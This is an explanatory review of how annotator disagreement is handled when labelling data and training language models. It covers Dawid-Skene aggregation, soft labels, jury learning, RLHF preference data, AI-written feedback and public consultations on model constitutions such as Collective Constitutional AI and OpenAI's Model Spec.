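Majority vote is simple, and it works well when a question has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. However, majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Applied to toxic comments, their method works as follows:

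1. Guess the label of every comment, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the annotator recognises toxic comments and how often they recognise non-toxic ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies how common a label is by the probability that each annotator would have answered as they did if that label were true. Suppose that toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common and that five annotators split three to two. The three who say "not toxic" are right 95% of the time, whichever label is true, and the two who say "toxic" are right 75% of the time. The two products are:

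- not toxic: 0.5 × 0.95³ × 0.25² = 0.0268
- toxic: 0.5 × 0.05³ × 0.75² = 0.000035

Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives the majority's answer a probability of about 99.9%, although only 60% of the annotators chose it. If the accuracies were reversed, the majority's answer would have a probability of only 7%, and the two dissenters' answer would be more likely. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a similar example with three annotators. Two choose the same label, but the model gives that label a probability of only 11%, partly because it is rare.

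The 99.9% depends on assuming that each comment has a single true label and that annotators make errors independently. Multiplying the probabilities treats the three majority votes as separate pieces of evidence. If those annotators had copied from each other, their three votes would count as only one, and the probability would fall to 68%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case with three AI annotators, two of which tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data and prompt templates. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label in this case, even when it is given each annotator's correct error rate.

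The assumption of a single true label matters most when people give their own opinions. In the ten-comment example, annotators D and E always dissented together. The method would count their dissent as error, lower its estimate of their accuracy and give their future votes less weight. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer model, NUTMEG, that reduces this problem by estimating a separate true label for each demographic group.

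Weighting can help considerably when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. In one version, annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three answers per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1%. A simpler rule that gave each annotator a single weight did no better than majority vote. Without the two annotators who were usually wrong, the Dawid-Skene method's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Every simulated item had one true label, so these results don't apply to questions without one.

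The settings a developer chooses can also affect the labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset in advance and used that subset to set each annotator's starting error rates. It also gave in-house experts initial credit roughly equivalent to 50 correct answers. These choices may well be sensible, but others would need to know them to reproduce the labels.

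### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split itself, such as 60% "not toxic" and 40% "toxic". The developer can then train a model to predict these shares instead of the majority's answer. A common measure of the model's error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ h × log(h / p)

Here h is the share of annotators who gave an answer, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If one model gives "not toxic" a probability of 95% and another gives it 70%, the first model's error against the soft label is 0.56 and the second's is 0.02. Training on the majority label reverses the ranking, with errors of 0.05 and 0.36, because it rewards confidence in the majority's answer even when annotators were divided.

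*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on natural language inference, using 3,113 items with 100 answers each. Soft labels barely changed how often the model predicted the most common answer (77.8% against 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance). But they made the model better at recognising which items people disagree about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

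Label smoothing is cheaper because it needs no extra annotators. It trains the model to be a little less certain about every item. In Kohli's tests it did not improve this correlation, because it treats clear and ambiguous items alike.

The number of answers a developer needs per item depends on the purpose. In Kohli's experiments, about 10 gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but identifying the most disputed items took 20 to 50. Kohli expects these thresholds to differ for other tasks. Most datasets have far fewer answers per item. If two of five randomly chosen annotators call a comment toxic, the share who would do so in the population they come from could plausibly be from about 5% to 85%. A soft label based on five people is therefore a poor estimate of wider opinion, even though it accurately records their answers.

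### Predicting each annotator

A soft label doesn't show who disagreed, so some developers train a model to predict each annotator's answer. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. One adds a separate output for each annotator to a shared text model. The other represents each annotator by a set of numbers learned from their previous answers. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items.

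*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition that tested both soft labels and individual predictions. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. In one task they predicted the distribution of annotators' answers to an item, and in the other they predicted each annotator's answer.

The organisers scored predicted distributions over unordered answers with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. They used the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale because it also depends on how far apart the ratings are, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 adds less to the error than mistaking it for a 1. They scored individual predictions by the share of wrong answers or, for scales, the average distance from the right rating as a fraction of the scale. They adapted the measures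 for the inference dataset, where annotators could choose several labels.

The table compares the lowest error on each dataset with the error of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or answer in the training data. A perfect score would be zero.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Distribution: best system | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best system | Individuals: baseline |
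|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Natural language inference | 500 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the best system was wrong about 28.9% of individual answers, against 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The gains were much larger on the two datasets where the same four people labelled every item. Those annotators also wrote explanations of their answers, which the best systems used, so the results may not apply to datasets that contain only labels.

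The three highest-ranked systems all predicted individual answers first and then combined them into a distribution. The winning system benefited greatly from examples of an annotator's earlier answers and hardly at all from demographic information, much as Orlikowski and colleagues had found. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether such models can predict new people's answers.

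### Jury learning

A developer who can predict individual answers still has to decide whose answers should count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), the developer makes this choice openly by choosing the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. For each new comment, a model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate it. The system draws 100 random juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

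Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, and these comments were more divisive than the rest.

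This shows that the choice of jury can matter, but not that the new verdicts were better. The figure also combines the effects of changing the type of model and changing the group whose views it predicted. For the jurors that moderators chose, the new model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.62 is still large when a rating of 1 is enough for a comment to count as toxic.

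Simulated jurors don't exchange reasons as real jurors do, and nothing stops a developer from choosing a prejudiced jury. Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives.

### The case for consensus and the case for perspectives

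Oortwijn and colleagues argue that unless a study aims to collect different viewpoints, disagreement is a sign that the task was poorly designed or described. They want complete agreement on any dataset used as the standard for training or testing a system. Discarding disputed items doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the right output undefined for those items. In one of their examples, annotators disagreed on whether "missiles explode" is true of some, most or all missiles. Some were probably thinking of missiles that do explode and others of missiles that could. Guidelines that specified the intended meaning would resolve the disagreement.

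Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, reply that no amount of clarification removes all disagreement. They cite research in which raters identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed in more than half of cases, and structured group discussion did not eliminate the disagreement. Like Fazelpour and Fleisher, they warn that a majority can outvote the few real experts. They add that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. In an emotion recognition study by Cabitza and colleagues, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

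Supporters of consensus can answer that guidelines should tell annotators which perspective to adopt, but someone still has to choose that perspective. Perspectivists have to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, which Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

Most of the disagreements about philosophy articles came from inconsistent labelling and none came from competing interpretations, which supports checking for mistakes first. Only 21% came from a badly specified task, so there is less support for the claim that disagreement reflects poor task specification. The annotators were a few academics answering fairly factual questions, so the results provide little evidence about disagreements over toxicity or offensiveness.

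In practice the two positions overlap. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend an "ambiguous" label for items with several readings, and they want developers to flag and report any disagreement they can't resolve. Cabitza and colleagues accept a discussion that ends in a single label as a weak form of perspectivism, provided everyone can state their view. A developer can therefore look for faults in the task first, fix them, and keep the disagreement that remains. The dispute is hardest to avoid in tasks such as content moderation, where people's values differ but the system must still make one decision.

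### AI suggestions shown to annotators

Annotators may also agree because they all saw the same suggestion from an AI model. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested this with 18 volunteers who labelled ambiguous videos, many resembling surveillance footage. They marked when each event began and ended, named it and judged whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with AI suggestions they could edit or delete, for a total of 180 sessions.

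Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and increased chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67. Most of the change was in when annotators marked events as starting and ending. The spread of start times fell by 27% and that of end times by 42%, while the variety of event labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed (from 1.18 to 1.17). Entropy fell slightly more for judgements of "normal" or "abnormal", from 0.64 to 0.60.

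The volunteers relabelled half of the segments the AI suggested and left only 24% unchanged. But they never deleted a suggestion, which may mean the AI influenced which events they considered worth marking. Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that their study was too small to rule out subtle effects on labels or the loss of minority views. They also tested only one AI model and one labelling tool, and all the volunteers had university affiliations.

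Even limited influence from AI suggestions is a problem for methods that assume annotators make errors independently. If a suggestion misleads three annotators in the same way, the Dawid-Skene method counts the mistake as three independent judgments. Developers who show annotators AI suggestions should therefore keep each suggestion alongside the annotator's final answer and note which items people labelled without help.

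### Releasing annotator-level labels

The strongest argument for releasing each annotator's labels is that others can use them to calculate a majority vote, a soft label or a weighted estimate, but cannot recover the individual labels from any of these. With the individual labels, outsiders can test whether a different way of combining them would have changed the result. Cabitza and colleagues point to the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an initiative that urges researchers to publish datasets with individual labels. The Learning with Disagreements competition depended on such labels, and its organisers released them for all four datasets, along with coded annotator identities and information on age and gender.

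Privacy is the most serious objection. Jury learning works best with detailed personal information, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could link such records to other data and expose, for example, an annotator's sexual orientation. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection. The competition's paraphrase dataset had only four annotators and included their age, gender, nationality and education, which could be enough for a colleague to recognise them. Even without demographic details, hundreds of answers about political or religious comments, linked by one code, can reveal a lot about a person's beliefs.

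Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about these risks before they start and using differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data or results to hide any one person's contribution. However, the noise most distorts results for small groups, whose views are often already hidden by a majority vote. Developers can also publish coded answers without demographic details and give only vetted researchers access to the rest. Anyone could then recalculate the labels, but fewer people could check for differences between groups.

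Cost is mainly an objection to collecting more answers. Going from five to twenty answers per item on 10,000 items means paying for 150,000 more judgements, and Cabitza and colleagues accept that involving many raters can be impractical in fields such as medicine. Publishing answers a developer has already collected costs much less, although someone must still prepare the files and assess the privacy risk.

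## Disagreement in the preference data that trains language models

Preference data consists of annotators' choices between two model answers. Developers commonly use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites research that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets. Less than a quarter of that disagreement was pure error.

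### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually begin by training a reward model, a language model adapted to give each answer a single number, its reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard approach, which relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it.

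Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer). Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. The average penalty is

−0.6 × log σ(gap) − 0.4 × log σ(−gap)

which is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6. The gap is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

A 60–40 split between responses A and B could come from two very different groups of 100 people. In one, everyone slightly prefers A and would choose it six times out of ten. In the other, 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. The reward model learns the same gap between A and B from either group. The developer could tell the groups apart by asking the same people again. People with a slight preference would repeat their earlier answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with fixed preferences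 would always repeat it.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap / penalty weight). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with a penalty weight of 1 and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1. So even when the reward model captures the split accurately, the finished model may almost never give the answer that 40% of people wanted.

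### When only the majority's answer remains

If the developer takes a majority vote first, the dataset records only that annotators chose A over B, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous choice. The penalty becomes −log σ(gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stays finite because the reward model also has to fit many other comparisons and because, as Lambert notes, developers commonly go through the data only once. But the data no longer contain the information needed to set the gap at 0.41, the value that matches a 60–40 split.

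Recording one randomly chosen annotator's answer per comparison distorts less. Over many similar comparisons, about 60% of the labels will favour answers like A, so the reward model can still learn a moderate gap. But nobody can tell which comparisons were disputed.

Developers can also lose information about how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators compared two answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

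### Effects on a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such decisions matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

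The researchers used the ratings to train seven language models with direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the models before this training.

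| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. However, averaging worked almost as well, even though an average hides whether the raters disagreed. The experiment therefore supports using everybody's ratings more strongly than it supports keeping opposing views separate. The amount of data probably mattered as well. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so only about 260 answers can have had unanimous ratings, while the full dataset contained 5,475 toxicity ratings. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model reflects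 the range of its raters' views.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with two-point ratings. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

To test how the choice of raters affects a model, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Replacing majority vote with the full set of ratings changed toxicity scores by 0.084, more than twice the difference between the models trained on men's and women's ratings, so the aggregation rule deserves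 at least as much documentation as the make-up of the annotator pool.

### Answers without a settled preference

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that this is often false. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, or misunderstand the task.

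Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings or similar faults and one as a real but unsettled view. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

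Their other data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline. Three pairs of prompts had essentially the same meaning in different words. An annotator's scores for the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

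To test whether inconsistency affects majority judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results show a lower figure. Using only the more consistent half reversed the judgement for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, which total 28 (18.7%), so 11.3% seems the safer estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

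The test also defines inconsistency in an unusual way, by comparing how widely an annotator's scores vary within a topic, such as harm to children, with how widely they vary across random sets of prompts. Because prompts on one topic can range from harmless to dangerous, an annotator who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones may look less consistent than one who reacts mainly to the topic. The more consistent half also gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the dataset stricter. Like the quality checks in the DICES chatbot study, this filter is meant to remove poor work but can also change whose views remain.

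Still, the evidence shows that some disagreement should not be kept as a record of people's values. An annotator who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 is being inconsistent, and training a model to respect both scores would help nobody. Even Xu and colleagues, who regard preserving human variation as an end in itself, exclude mistakes such as misread instructions. Non-attitudes are harder to exclude because the annotator may have followed the instructions. A developer can publish these answers but give them little or no weight in training, so that others can test a different rule. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether such weighting produces a better reward model.

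Detecting unstable answers need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would help separate the two groups in the 60–40 example, but they cannot show whether annotators understand the question in the same way. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive", and both will be perfectly consistent. Interviews with annotators, or statistical tests of whether groups interpret an item differently, can reveal this.

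### Conflicting labels as errors

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, successfully took the opposite approach, treating conflicting labels mostly as mistakes to correct. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small portion, and AI models labelled more, guided by similar examples people had checked. The researchers then filtered the rest with reward models and AI judges, and kept 26 million comparisons.

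A reward model trained on this selection averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. When the researchers added comparisons from the discarded pool with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, the average rose to 88.6. The increase suggests that many of the original labels were errors rather than legitimate minority views, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

The main limitation is that benchmarks of this kind typically designate one answer as better, so a reward model loses points if it learns that people are divided. The approach makes most sense for questions with checkable answers. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. When they also had detailed guidance and could use search engines and AI tools, the improvement was 3.2 points, as expected if many wrong labels came from a lack of information.

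Liu and colleagues also tagged comparisons by how objective and controversial they were. A developer could use such tags to limit reversals to factual questions and leave disputes about tone or politics unchanged.

### More than one acceptable answer

Annotators may have no strong preference because they find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. For these prompts, a dataset that recorded only the top answer would have left out at least one other answer that most of its raters accepted.

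Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the actual 79%. This result therefore doesn't show that participants belonged to groups with different cultural outlooks, although some of their written explanations suggest that they did.

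The study is more informative about the question developers ask. In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most support, and a forced choice would have produced a winner anyway. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model can handle such ties if the developer keeps all the votes, because an even split gives both answers roughly equal rewards. Keeping only the majority choice prevents this. Even with all the votes, a forced choice cannot show whether people liked both answers or disliked both, because the model uses only the difference between the two rewards.

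### Keeping several preferences

A developer can train separate reward models for different groups instead of one for everybody. In the 60–40 example with fixed preferences, one model would strongly favour A and the other B. Each model then has fewer comparisons to learn from, and the developer must decide which one to use for a given user.

The developer also has to choose the groups, and demographic groups often predict ratings poorly. In the harm ratings, Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% with interactions between traits, partly because the prompts differed so much in harmfulness. But in Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, agreement within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. Li and colleagues predicted harm ratings significantly better when they adapted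 models to individual annotators, but this requires earlier answers from each person, which a developer won't have for a new user.

Another option is to learn a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. For people with fixed preferences, the distribution might put 60% of its weight on a reward gap of +3 between responses A and B, and 40% on a gap of −3. This predicts that A wins 59% of comparisons, almost the same as a single gap of 0.41 predicts. The developer can't tell from the votes on one comparison which description is right, so they need several judgments from each annotator, linked by a code. They still need a rule for choosing a response, such as picking the one with the highest average reward or avoiding any that some people strongly dislike.

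**MaxMin objectives** build such a rule into training. They aim for the highest possible reward for whichever group is worst off. Suppose a compromise answer, C, is also available, and the groups' rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Reward for the 60% group | Reward for the 40% group | Weighted average | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

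Training on the average favours the response with the highest mean reward across groups, while a MaxMin objective favours the response whose lowest group reward is highest. The MaxMin objective protects the smaller group, but it also gives a very small group with extreme views a great deal of influence. If a group's rewards come from a few inconsistent annotators, the trained model may mostly reflect their errors.

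Comparing the two groups' rewards in the table also requires a reward of 5 to mean the same for both groups. Bradley-Terry training can't establish this, because it determines only the gaps between rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit its members' choices equally well, but that group would then never count as worst off. The developer has to make a further assumption to compare the groups, and that assumption can decide the outcome.

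These methods require more computing and annotation, which Xu and colleagues accept in order to represent different values. Chua and colleagues point out that a method can model many preferences and still select a single answer to each prompt.

### Feedback written by AI models

Many developers avoid the cost of human annotators by asking an AI model to compare the answers. Lambert estimates that one preference costs $1 or more from a human and less than one cent from an AI model. The best-known version of this method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a set of principles, called a constitution. For each comparison, an AI model receives the prompt, two answers and one or more of the principles, and selects the better answer. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on human ones.

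When a model labels preference data using written principles, human disagreement can affect the result mostly before labelling begins, while people are choosing the principles. Some developers invite the public to help choose them. Once the principles are fixed, people who would have rejected them have no vote on individual answers. The labelling model's own training also influences its labels, and that training may have included human preference data already reduced to majority choices.

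AI labels can still vary. If one principle favours answer A and another favours answer B, the label depends on which principle the system draws. Repeated draws might produce a 60–40 split, but that would measure conflict between the principles, not the share of people who want each answer. A model's 60% probability for A doesn't directly measure that share either. The developer can treat it as an estimate of human opinion only after comparing such probabilities with the votes of several people on the same items.

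Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Consistent AI labels are therefore weak evidence that people would agree. Asking several models doesn't necessarily help, because they may share biases. Liu and colleagues merged the votes of a group of AI judges into one label, which also hides any disagreement between the judges.

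Some developers send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model. This can preserve human disagreement where it matters most, provided the disputed items are among those sent to people. If the system selects items based on the AI model's uncertainty, it will miss those that divide people but on which the model is confident. Also sending a random sample to several people would show how often this happens.

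Human answers are not always a sound standard either. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that high agreement between an AI judge and human annotators means little if the humans had no real preference. They also warn that people may endorse an abstract principle they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Developers can test for this by wording the same principle in different ways and by asking people to choose between conflicting principles.

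### What a preference dataset must record

A list of chosen and rejected answers is enough to train a reward model, but not to find out how the developer handled disagreement. For that, others need the following:

| Record | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Each annotator's original answer under a code, including ties and "cannot judge" | Whether a recorded choice was unanimous or disputed, and how strongly people felt |
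| The instructions, the answers in the order shown and the models that wrote them | Whether annotators applied the same criteria, and whether order affected their choices |
| Repeated and reworded items, with the time of each answer | Whether individual annotators had stable preferences |
| Every annotator and comparison the developer removed, with the reason | Whether quality checks changed whose views remained |
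| The rule for converting answers into training pairs, including ties, weights and reversed labels | Whether the original answers produce the published dataset |
| For AI labels, the model version, full prompt, principles used and each separate vote | Whether another model, wording or principle would have changed the label |
| The comparisons used in each training run, and any groups with separate rewards | Which preferences influenced the finished model |

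According to Xu and colleagues, HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, and a later update added the individual annotations. As of 2026, however, no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, according to Lambert.

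## Disagreement among stakeholders over what a model should do

Annotators usually work under rules that someone else wrote. Stakeholders may disagree about the rules themselves, and more labelling cannot settle that disagreement.

Fazelpour and Fleisher give "successful employee" as an example of a contested concept that developers must make measurable. Suppose a personnel manager defines success as staying for two years, while a sales director defines it as meeting sales targets. If the company picks the two-year definition, annotators can check old personnel files and agree almost perfectly, but the sales director will still think the model predicts the wrong thing.

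People can also agree about what an answer contains but disagree about whether it is harmful. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes a prompt from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants rated possible criteria for a good answer. On average they favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user, which are hard to combine. They opposed helping the manager within the limits of the law.

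It is often hard to find out who settled a disagreement over what a model should do. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents on six families of language models from five companies. He often couldn't tell who had chosen a model's objectives, and he found that developers rarely explain which objective takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI is more open about its role. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company states that it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct the model. When a company keeps this authority, the members of the public it consults have only an advisory role.

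### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Huang and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

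Polis represents each participant's votes as a row of numbers, places people with similar rows close together and divides them into groups. The groups therefore reflect opinions about the statements, not age, income or party. In this exercise Polis found two groups, which agreed on most statements but disagreed on some, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

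The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, merged those that repeated the same idea, and reworded the resulting list as instructions for choosing between two answers, the form that Constitutional AI requires. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

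Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. These were research models, so Anthropic was not committed to adopting the public's text. In 2024 the company added one principle from that text, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The project's votes are also public, so outsiders can look up the statements that failed.

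### How a divisive statement drops out

To find statements that every group accepts, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree and multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total keeps a few unanimous votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 1. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the estimate for that group is 2/3 instead of 1.

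Suppose 100 people vote on four statements about a chatbot, and the software divides them into a group of 60 and a group of 40.

| Statement | Group of 60: agree | Group of 40: agree | Everyone: agree | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support factual claims with evidence | 54 | 34 | 88% | 0.74 |
| Use humour where it fits | 33 | 24 | 57% | 0.33 |
| Give your own opinion on political questions when asked | 57 | 4 | 61% | 0.11 |
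| Never give your own opinion on political questions | 3 | 36 | 39% | 0.06 |

If the final text has room for two statements, a simple count selects the ones on evidence and political opinions, while the cross-group score selects the ones on evidence and humour. The humour statement has fewer supporters than the one on political opinions, but more than half of each group accepts it. As intended, the cross-group score prevents the larger group from imposing a rule that nine in ten members of the smaller group reject.

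However, the final text contains nothing about political opinions, the subject people cared about most. Users will still ask the chatbot for its political opinions, and its answers will depend on the remaining principles and the rest of its training, both of which the developer controls. Dropping a divisive statement therefore leaves the decision to the developer, and readers of the final text can't tell that anyone disagreed.

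The result also depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose five members of the larger group object to a statement because it would harm them, and the other 95 people accept it. The statement scores 0.88, higher than any statement in the table. If the software had put those five in their own group, the score would be 0.14. Cross-group selection protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a cluster.

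### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. For the collective alignment exercise it published that August, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

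OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, apply the Spec to rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The main differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

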